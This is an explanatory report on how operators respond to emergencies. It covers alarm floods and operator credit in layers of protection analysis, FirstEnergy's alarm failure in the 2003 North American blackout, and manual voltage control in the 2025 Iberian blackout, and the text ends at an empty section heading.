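The flood threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is the fairest comparison, because the other two limits are meant for long periods of operation. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about twelve times that threshold. The standards' targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, so the threshold is not a precise limit on human ability, but a rate that far above it was clearly more than operators could handle.

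A daily average can hide a flood of alarms. Emerson, which supplies control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator. A console that received the 275 Milford Haven alarms in 11 minutes and no others that day would have met that target. Emerson therefore also lists a maximum of ten alarms in any ten-minute period.

Many plants have struggled to meet the targets even when running normally. In the consortium's study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, about a third achieved the EEMUA rate for normal operation, another quarter had one or two alarms per ten minutes, and roughly 40% had more. During upsets, according to *Chemical Engineering*, rates in the hundreds per ten minutes are common and can last for hours.

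The flood of alarms explains why the operators were unlikely to find the right one at the end, but not why they kept the unit running in the earlier hours, when shutting it down would have prevented the explosion.

### Giving the operator's response a number

Process engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will happen. They start with an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, and estimate how many times a year it will occur. They list the independent layers that could each stop it from becoming an accident, and multiply the frequency of the event by the probability that each layer fails when needed. If the result is higher than the company's target, the plant needs another layer or a more reliable one.

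Companies do much of this work to meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. The standard describes layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in an informative annex, so companies may use another method (IEC, 2016).

Suppose that an upset overfills a vessel once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown then fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is

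*0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,*

or one accident in 10,000 years. For a company with 100 such vessels, that is one accident a century.

Now suppose that the upset begins because the vessel's level sensor sticks at a normal reading, and that the alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm will stay silent on exactly the occasions when the operator needs it. The operator's credit disappears and the calculation becomes

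*0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,*

or one accident in 1,000 years. If the automatic shutdown also used that sensor, nothing would be left to stop the upset, and the company could expect an accident every ten years.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one layer failing does not make the next more likely to fail. Poor maintenance, which HSE found at Milford Haven, can break this assumption even when the layers share no parts. If the plants where alarms fail are also the plants where shutdown valves stick, the shutdown might fail 1 time in 10 when the alarm has already failed. The result would again be one accident in 1,000 years, although the company's paperwork would still show one in 10,000.

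### What the operator must be able to do

A company can usually claim a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. HSE describes this figure as the typical assumption for a well-designed system and accepts a lower one only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, says that a company claiming to reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system and meet IEC 61511. A claim of ten or less still requires more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm needs.

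In the talk *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016), an engineer at HSE's laboratory, summarised a complete human layer as "detect – think – do". The operator must receive the alarm, work out what it requires and have a way to do it. The calculation should include the reliability of the valve or pump the operator uses, because a correct decision has no effect if the valve does not move. These requirements cover most of what an operator needs to have effective authority, although analysts can easily overlook in a LOPA study whether the operator needs permission to stop production.

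The operator also needs time to respond. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. If a vessel's level rises by 1% a minute, overfilling begins at 95% and the response takes ten minutes, the alarm must sound at 85% or lower. An alarm at 75% would give the operator another ten minutes, but it might also sound during harmless fluctuations and add to the alarms he has to read.

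According to Chambers, HSE would refuse to credit the operator as an independent protection layer if he depended on the normal control system's sensor and alarm display, used the same valve or pump as another layer, or had other demands on his time. At Milford Haven, the operators relied on a control system that gave the wrong valve position while they were trying to recover the unit and answer hundreds of alarms. Under those rules, HSE would have refused credit for their response, even if it had looked good in a study of normal operation.

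The rule about other demands is very strict if taken literally, because almost every control-room operator has other work. Under this rule, it is also a problem to count the same person as both part of the control system and a safeguard against its failure. British guidance for fuel storage sites treats the operator who controls tank filling as part of the normal control system. If his mistake starts the upset, he is a poor choice for the independent person meant to notice it.

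### Assumed more often than measured

The best evidence on how companies use these numbers comes from a review that followed the December 2005 accident at the Buncefield depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Companies running similar sites then sent HSE their LOPA studies of tank overfilling. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies and found that companies usually gave the operator's response a failure probability of 0.1, which they had taken from the standard without justifying it for their own site. Many also failed to show that their layers were independent, because the same level gauge or controller often served more than one layer.

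At one site, the company listed the failure of a tank gauge as a possible cause of an overfill, then counted an alarm from the same gauge as a safeguard. It gave the alarm layer a failure probability of 0.3. Leaving aside the double counting, the reviewers thought this figure was reasonable for an operator with nothing else to do at the time. Companies customarily use 0.1, which is three times more optimistic, even for busy operators.

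Other companies claimed much more. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a site where one operator read a tank's level from a gauge and a second checked it by dipping the tank. The company gave each operator a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get one failure in a million. Two people who work together are likely to share assumptions and trust each other's readings, so the second check may add little. HSE's human factors specialists regarded even 1 in 1,000 as very low for a single operator. An engineer at one company could not say where its error figures had come from, only that the company had always used them.

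In the example of the overfilled vessel, changing only the figure for the operator has a large effect:

| Probability that the operator fails | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---:|
| 0.001, as some companies claimed | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.1, the customary figure | 10,000 years |
| 0.3, as at the site with the tank gauge | about 3,300 years |
| 1, no credit for the operator | 1,000 years |

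The vessel and its automatic shutdown are the same in every row, so a company could meet a target of one accident in 100,000 years by choosing a more favourable number for the operator, without changing anything at the plant. Only one of the 15 studies had tested how much its result depended on such choices, though the test requires only simple arithmetic.

Chambers and colleagues accepted the companies' descriptions without visiting the sites, and fuel depots are simpler than refineries. The review shows that the companies had not justified their numbers, but it does not show that the numbers were wrong. Chambers and Pearson saw better evidence in some later studies, after the industry had received detailed guidance, but none of those studies listed a human factors specialist on its team.

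### Earning the credit

Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy that works on human reliability, argues that companies are too reluctant to count operators as safety barriers. Instruments fail too, it says, and a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But the institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* notes that LOPA allows only one human layer per scenario, so a company cannot keep adding supervisors until it meets its target.

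Alarm rationalisation is one way to justify the credit. A team reviews every alarm, removes those that require no action, and records the cause, correct response and time available for each of the rest. It also sets priorities so that urgent alarms stand out. This addresses the floods and gives the LOPA team a specific task to assess. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, presents a method that Dow Chemical developed for LOPA teams because they often found it hard to judge how much credit an operator deserved.

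Rationalisation still produces only a prediction, which Bridges and Clark (2011), also of the Process Improvement Institute, recommend validating with drills or with records of how operators responded to real alarms. Nuclear regulators similarly require crews to demonstrate credited actions on a simulator. If operators succeed in all of 29 independent drills, a company can be 95% confident that they fail less than 1 time in 10 under those conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take 299 drills without a failure, and below 1 in 1,000 nearly 3,000. A plant can plausibly collect evidence for the customary 1 in 10, but hardly any plant could for the lower figures that some fuel depots claimed.

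The conditions of the drill matter just as much. An operator who expects a drill and hears a single alarm has a much easier task than the Milford Haven operators, who had been dealing with an upset for five hours. To justify counting the operator as a barrier in that situation, the drill would have to include the flood of alarms and at least one false reading.

Most of the studies in the 2009 review, many of them by consultants, recommended depending less on the operator. Eleven of the 15 proposed a new safety instrumented system, typically one that would close the tank's inlet valve automatically. A person would then not have to respond in time, but closing the valve could create another hazard if a ship's pumps are still sending fuel to the tank.

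## The 2003 North American blackout and the operator's written authority to cut load

On 14 August 2003, alarms stopped arriving in the control room of the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy, and for more than an hour nobody acted on the failure. During that time, three major power lines touched trees and disconnected. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented it, and FirstEnergy's operators had written authority to do so.

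The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south. FirstEnergy answered to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) and AEP to PJM Interconnection, both of them reliability coordinators, organisations that oversee the grid across a wider region.

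### An afternoon without alarms

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. At 14:41 the server that ran the software failed. The system automatically moved the server's programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who did not tell the operators. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm software was still frozen, and the IT staff did not check with the control room that alarms had returned.

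The rest of the system mostly kept working. It collected valid data and passed them to MISO and AEP, and operators could still control equipment through it. But while both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew straight lines at the last valid value.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
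|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generating unit at Eastlake shuts down | Operators are already asking power stations to support low voltages |
| 14:14 | Voltages are sagging | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
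| 15:19 | Power has shifted to the remaining lines | AEP calls again; the operator replies that he has no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | No alarm; power stations and MISO call within minutes |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing around Akron | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
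| 15:56 | The Sammis–Star line is heavily loaded | PJM calls to warn of the overload; FirstEnergy cannot confirm it |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star disconnects and the cascade begins | Nobody has cut any load |

The first three lines to fail sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall beneath them. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. As each line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower.

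The people calling FirstEnergy's control room had better information than its operators. A technician at AEP's end of the Star–South Canton line had confirmed the 14:27 fault from the equipment. But FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm, and a minute after the second call AEP decided to treat its own correct record as a "fluke". The Perry nuclear station called three times, and on the last call its operator warned that the plant would soon disconnect. At 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff still thought that AEP must have lost something important. The operators showed an unusual form of automation bias, since they trusted an alarm system that was producing no alarms.

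### The coordinator's state estimator

MISO was still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy and should have been able to see the danger independently. It relied on a state estimator, which is software that works out the condition of the whole grid from incomplete and slightly inaccurate measurements. The software combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network to estimate the voltage at every connection point and the power on every line. In the standard method, it chooses the set of voltages *x* that minimises

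*J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²*

Here *zᵢ* is a meter reading, *hᵢ(x)* is what that meter should read if the voltages are *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error, so accurate meters get more weight.

Suppose one meter shows 500 MW entering a substation and the meters on its two outgoing lines show 300 MW and 191 MW. Ignoring losses, 9 MW is missing. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate spreads the error equally among them, giving 497 MW in and 303 MW and 194 MW out. Now suppose the second outgoing line has disconnected but the model still shows it in service. All 500 MW flows along the first line, but in the model the two lines must share it. No set of voltages fits the readings, so the software either finds no solution or returns one with too large an error to use.

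A second program, contingency analysis, needs a valid estimate to work. It simulates the loss of one line or power station at a time and recalculates the flows. Grid companies use it to check whether they meet the N-1 rule, which requires them to withstand the loss of any single element.

MISO's estimator failed twice that day because its model treated lines that were out of service as in service. At 12:15 it produced a large error, which an analyst traced to one such line. While looking for the fault, he had turned off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes. After getting a good result, he forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered that the trigger was off at about 14:40, but by then a tree had taken out the Stuart–Atlanta line, in a neighbouring coordinator's area. A MISO operator mistakenly said this line was in service, so an engineer spent about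 20 minutes trying to fit the readings to a model that still included it. A telephone call to PJM established that the line was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third major line.

The loss of Stuart–Atlanta mattered only because it disabled the software that should have warned of the other losses; it had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. MISO received a signal when Harding–Chamberlin failed, but its display listed the opened circuit breakers without identifying their line. Its staff discovered the loss that evening when they went through the breaker log.

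FirstEnergy's own state estimator ran every 30 minutes. The company's contingency analysis had been causing problems since 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had doubts about the grid, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

### 1,500 megawatts before 16:05:57

AEP noticed the overload on the Star–South Canton line and at 15:35 asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of "transmission loading relief", a procedure that cuts back power trades between companies. The procedure normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line failed within seven. Even with more time it would have helped little, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. The Task Force concluded that only a large cut in load around Cleveland could have relieved the overload.

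Investigators modelled such a cut at two points in the afternoon. Before 15:41, disconnecting 500 MW would have reduced the loading on Star–South Canton from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and another 500 MW would have reduced it to 81%. This might not have saved the line, which had already touched a tree, but in the model it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis–Star. By the time Sammis–Star was about to fail, a cut of 1,500 MW was needed. That would have lowered the line's loading from 120% to 101% of its rating and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal, just above the investigators' minimum of 95%. The Task Force judged that a cut of this size could have averted the blackout before 16:05:57, but not afterwards.

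The Cleveland–Akron area was using 6,715 MW, so the operators would have had to disconnect about 22% of it. The blackout disconnected 61,800 MW.

FirstEnergy's operators may not have been able to cut the load in time. The company had no automatic scheme to do it, and the operators could open few of the relevant breakers remotely. The company's plan for cutting off customers was meant for power shortages and relied on calling out staff to switch off groups of customers in turn. If the operators had recognised the emergency at 15:45, they would have had 21 minutes. The investigators modelled the effect of the cut on the grid, but not how long the company would have needed to make it. After the blackout, the industry's standards body, NERC, ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction.

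### Why nobody used the authority

NERC's policies already gave operators the authority and the responsibility to cut load in an emergency. According to the Task Force, operators at FirstEnergy, MISO, PJM and AEP took no emergency action because they did not know or understand enough about the state of the grid.

Missing information explains most of the delay before about 15:45. The operators had no alarms, no contingency results and no wall map board showing which lines were out. But their screens still showed the correct breaker positions to anyone who looked, and outsiders had been telephoning since 14:32. After the first call, an operator could have opened the display for the Star substation, noticed that no alarm had accompanied the fault and asked whether the alarms were working.

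Whether an operator thinks of doing this depends on training and on how the control room is organised. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had never been through a major disturbance or practised one on a simulator. Alarm failures were familiar, and one employee who had worked at the desk told investigators that this one did not surprise him. Yet the company had no procedure to ensure operators knew whether their tools were working. The operators also rarely shared what callers told them. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the one responsible for voltages sat across the hall.

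The log from the west desk mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, while the one from the east desk first mentions it at 15:45. It is unclear whether the west desk operator wrote his entry at the time or afterwards. If he wrote it at the time, one person in the room knew about the failure almost from the start, and talking to his colleagues would have helped more than a warning light.

After 15:45 the operators knew they were in serious trouble, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA (a measure of the total power on a line) for the Sammis–Star line, while PJM and MISO used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 MVA would therefore have exceeded PJM's limit but not FirstEnergy's, which may be one reason FirstEnergy could not confirm PJM's warning.

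The evidence that operators were reluctant to cut off customers is much weaker. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation out of a general concern that they "may hesitate" to cut load without such assurances. Investigators did not report that anyone at FirstEnergy had considered cutting load that afternoon and decided against it.

The concern is still reasonable, because an operator who cuts load causes a certain outage to prevent an uncertain one. Suppose that cutting 1,500 MW is sure to prevent the blackout and that both outages would last equally long. For everyone affected, taken together, the cut is worthwhile if the chance of a blackout without it is above 2.4% (1,500 divided by 61,800). An operator who counts only the customers around Cleveland and Akron would wait until the chance was above 22%. If the cut works, those customers will know only that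 the operator turned off their electricity. Legal protection helps with this dilemma, but for most of the afternoon FirstEnergy's operators did not know they faced it.

### What became mandatory

In 2003 NERC was a voluntary industry organisation that could not enforce its rules. Congress changed this in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. NERC now writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them with penalties. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved a major revision of the standards for grid operation.

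The central duty is in NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001, under which a transmission operator "shall act to maintain the reliability" of its area, either directly or by instructing others. The "transmission operator" here is the company, so it is up to the company to pass this authority on to the person at the desk. Power stations and local distribution companies must obey the transmission operator's instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

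In the same revision, NERC proposed to FERC a version of IRO-001 that also required companies to obey their reliability coordinator, with the same exceptions. This closed a gap in MISO's authority, since MISO had lacked the formal authority it needed because FirstEnergy had not signed its agreement with member companies. The Task Force thought that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

Another standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. This requirement would have made no difference in 2003, because the operators at FirstEnergy and MISO were already certified. The certificate covered basic operation but included very little about emergencies. NERC addressed this weakness more directly in February 2004, when it ordered five days a year of emergency training with realistic simulations.

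The rules about tools address FirstEnergy's failure most closely. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, and NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of coordinators. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples, which raise a warning if the software stops sending a regular signal. FERC issued its order on the two standards on 22 September 2016, 13 years after the blackout, according to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*.

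TOP-001 also gives system operators, its term for the people at the desk, the authority to approve planned maintenance of their monitoring tools. If the tools fail unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more, the company must tell its coordinator and any neighbours it knows are affected.

An auditor can check these duties to very different depths:

| Duty | Evidence an auditor can ask for |
|---|---|
| Act to keep the grid reliable | Dated logs and voice recordings, which companies must keep for at least 90 days |
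| Assess the state of the grid every 30 minutes | Computer logs for the last 30 days |
| Give operators authority over maintenance of their tools | A written procedure |
| Warn operators when the alarm software fails | Logs, printouts or a system specification |

Computer logs can show a single missed half-hour. A written procedure establishes only nominal authority, because an auditor cannot tell from it whether an operator would refuse to let the IT department restart a server during a busy afternoon. Recordings of real disturbances are better evidence, but most companies will have few of them.

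### The same afternoon under the present rules

The duty to act would probably have changed little at FirstEnergy, whose operators already had the authority to cut load. It helps an operator who knows that the grid is in danger, because cutting load then complies with the rules and waiting may violate them, but it does not help him discover that his screen is out of date.

The half-hourly assessment might have revealed the danger. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 15:05, the next assessment would have been due by about 15:35, half an hour before the deadline for cutting load. But it would have worked only if the software had received accurate data, and investigators could not determine whether FirstEnergy's software had. A 30-minute interval suits a slow decline like the one in Ohio much better than the faster collapse of the Iberian grid in 2025.

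An alarm monitor would have had the best chance of changing the outcome. If it had warned the operators by 14:20, they would have known about the failure 45 minutes before they lost the first of the three lines. But a monitor that checks only whether the alarm program is running would have missed the fault, just as the diagnostics did at 15:08. A more reliable design would regularly send a test alarm to the operator's screen and run on a separate computer, so that it could not fail along with the software it monitored. NERC's requirement does not specify either feature.

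Correcting the software was necessary but could not replace such a monitor. The Register (2004) reported that investigators had looked for a cyber attack and found an ordinary malfunction. General Electric, which supplied the system, and a contractor needed weeks to find the flaw in millions of lines of code, according to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, and FirstEnergy's spokesman said that the flaw had never appeared before. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reported that FirstEnergy installed the corrections and moved up its plans to replace the system. However, the alarms had failed in other ways before that day, and a new system would have its own flaws.

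Even with a warning, the operators would have had to monitor the grid by repeatedly searching many separate displays without knowing which one mattered. The Task Force therefore also recommended map boards, or an equivalent, with data that did not pass through the main computer system.

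## The 2025 Iberian blackout and voltage control by hand

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within 90 seconds of a sudden rise in voltage, and more than 50 million people lost power. Spain had spare equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand. By comparison, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had about an hour between the loss of their first major line and the start of the cascade.

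ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by two engineers from unaffected grid companies in Austria and Hungary. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's press summary, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

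### Reactive power and shunt reactors

Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Protection systems disconnect power stations when the voltage gets too high, because it can damage equipment. To control the voltage, operators have to control reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and any coil or capacitor connected to it, 100 times a second in Europe. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power does no useful work but strongly affects voltage. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a power station in northern Spain can do little about high voltage in the south.

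A transmission line behaves like a coil and a capacitor at once. Roughly, the reactive power it adds to the grid is

*Q = aV² − bI²*

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *a* and *b* depend on the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it. Suppose that two identical lines share a load and an operator connects a third. At the same voltage, the lines now produce 50% more reactive power and absorb a third less, so the voltage rises. For this reason, operators often switch lines off when demand is low.

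Large conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power automatically and continuously. Grid companies also use shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb a fixed amount of reactive power when connected. Spanish operators switched their reactors manually, whereas about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

Wind and solar plants can also help control voltage, but Spanish rules required them to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Under a typical setting, a plant absorbed up to about 20 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW it generated. If the plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

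### Two oscillations

At 12:03 the voltage in Spain began to swing up and down about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish TSO's own account, attributes this oscillation to a probable control fault at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers had known about for years.

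Red Eléctrica's operators responded with measures they had agreed in advance with the French TSO. They reduced exports to France and reconnected lines that had been out of service, ten by Bialek's count and 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). They set the direct-current link to France to carry a constant amount of power. They also disconnected shunt reactors because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down to 375 kV at some substations.

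The oscillations died away, but the measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power, the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed it, and the lower exports left other lines more lightly loaded. Much of the reduction in exports came from solar plants in the south, which absorbed less reactive power as they generated less. ENTSO-E's panel considered the damping successful and noted that the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards.

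EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. EPRI, an American research institute, wrote the review before the panel's final report came out, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it. EPRI estimated that the damping during the oscillations was close to zero and took this as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective. That inference is weak for the first oscillation, which would have continued for as long as the solar plant drove it, however well the grid damped other disturbances. But for the same reason, reconnecting lines may not have ended it. Red Eléctrica itself reports that the oscillation stopped once the plant had stabilised, so some of the switching may have raised the voltage for little benefit.

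### The collapse

| Time | On the grid | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:22 | Voltage rises as the second oscillation fades | Operators begin reconnecting shunt reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many substations | About 58% of shunt reactor capacity is in service |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW | Automatic protection |
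| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects and the grid collapses | None |

The voltage rise that began at 12:32 had several causes rather than a single fault. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which at the typical setting would have removed up to 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation was lost for unknown reasons. Demand on the transmission grid rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels were switching off automatically.

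The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. Its loss pushed the voltage up further, which led to more trips. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as an overvoltage on Europe's official scale for grid incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds.

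### What the operators had time to do

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the climb and the first major trip, and 79 seconds until the loss of synchronism. In that time they would have had to notice that this rise was different from the earlier ones, choose which reactors to connect and connect them. According to EPRI's figures, during one ten-minute period that morning they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current equipment, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, if they had already decided what to do, they could have managed two actions before the first trip and three before the loss of synchronism.

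The panel concluded that the remaining 42% of reactor capacity could not be connected in time. From 12:32 onwards, the operators had the right to act and working equipment, but in practice they could not control the outcome.

The ten minutes before that are harder to judge. The operators had begun reconnecting reactors at 12:22, and according to the panel this helped steady the voltage until 12:32. At their earlier pace, they could have reconnected all 17 reactors in that time. But the voltage was still below 420 kV, against a Spanish limit of 435 kV, and it had been too low minutes earlier. If a third oscillation had begun, extra reactors would have pulled the voltage down further. Keeping some in reserve was reasonable given what the operators knew.

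The information available to operators was poor. According to pv magazine, the panel found that they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying, and could not monitor rooftop solar panels. EPRI says that contingency analysis and similar software typically run every five to 15 minutes. Spanish operators made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and during the busiest periods any such check would have been out of date before it finished. EPRI could not establish which tools the control room had or what they displayed.

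Red Eléctrica recognised that it needed more voltage control. After the second oscillation, it asked for another gas-fired plant in Andalusia, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00. EPRI asks why the operators did not turn to hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly and had disconnected that morning for market reasons. EPRI found no answer in the public reports it reviewed. If suitable hydro plants were available in the south, they would have been a better option than the reactors and would also have helped against another oscillation.

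They would have had even more time the previous evening, when one of the two power stations due to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement, and the next day fewer large generators were controlling voltage than on any earlier day in 2025. There had also been warnings. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 435 kV, and protection systems disconnected some grid users. On the morning of the blackout, another rapid rise, between 11:04 and 11:09, tripped transformers that supplied the railways. Red Eléctrica wrote in its report that these trips can be considered a prelude to what happened later, but also that at noon there was no sign of what was coming. The operators at the desk may have seen the railway trips as a local problem, so both statements can be true of them. The statements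 are harder to reconcile for the engineers who planned the day, because they already knew about 22 April.

### Automatic equipment that made the disturbance worse

Slow manual switching contributed to the blackout, but the major trips were all automatic, and many should not have happened. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer tripped, well below the 435 kV that plants had to withstand.

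Red Eléctrica's explanation is that the voltage was too high on the plants' side of the transformer. Many Spanish wind and solar plants feed a shared 220 kV substation, where a transformer steps the voltage up to 400 kV. The transformer can adjust its ratio to keep the 220 kV side steady, but it usually waits 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment. For example, it may have settled on a ratio that gives 230 kV when the main grid is at 390 kV. If the grid then rises to 418 kV before the transformer adjusts, the plants' side reaches 246.5 kV, just above the normal Spanish limit of 245 kV. A relay there may disconnect the plants even though the main grid is within limits. The earlier oscillations made this more likely because the transformers had been adjusting to low voltage.

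Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Some relays acted on a voltage measured away from the plant's grid connection, without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV and some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.

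The panel could not explain every trip, and WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes its complaint that plant owners had no fault recordings for some of them. Modern Power Systems notes that the grid voltage at the first Badajoz trip was recorded as 435.4 kV, but that the trip itself may have affected the reading. Some protection systems clearly acted wrongly, but it is less clear how much of the lost generation would have stayed connected with correct settings.

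Automatic load shedding then worked as designed but did not stop the blackout. It disconnects consumers when the grid's frequency falls, but in Spain the frequency was falling because overvoltage had disconnected generators. Cutting off consumers reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, because too many generators had already been lost.

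An operator who suspected that load shedding would do harm had no time to stop it, and stopping it would not have saved the grid. The time to intervene was when engineers were checking relay settings. The panel now recommends that grid companies investigate unexpected disconnections even when nothing serious follows. If they had done this thoroughly after 22 April, they might have found some of the faulty settings in the six days before the blackout.

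### Red Eléctrica against the generating companies

Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that it had scheduled enough reactive capacity for 28 April and that the generators did not deliver it. The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. In June 2026, the president of their association, Aelec, accused it of running the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

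These accusations are compatible. Few conventional plants were running, and several of them absorbed less than they should have. EPRI explains that a plant met its obligation if it complied in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. It could miss its target for 15 minutes an hour without breaking the rule, and it faced no financial penalty if it did worse. The panel found that such shortfalls had occurred before. The disagreement is over whether Red Eléctrica was entitled to plan around what the plants were supposed to deliver, or should have allowed for what they usually delivered.

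ENTSO-E states that its report does not allocate liability, which is a matter for national authorities. Red Eléctrica nevertheless responded that it "did not fail" and that the report showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The report cannot clear anyone because it does not assess liability. In April 2026, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies. It alleged "very serious" breaches by Red Eléctrica and "serious" breaches by the companies. Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

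### Automating the reactors

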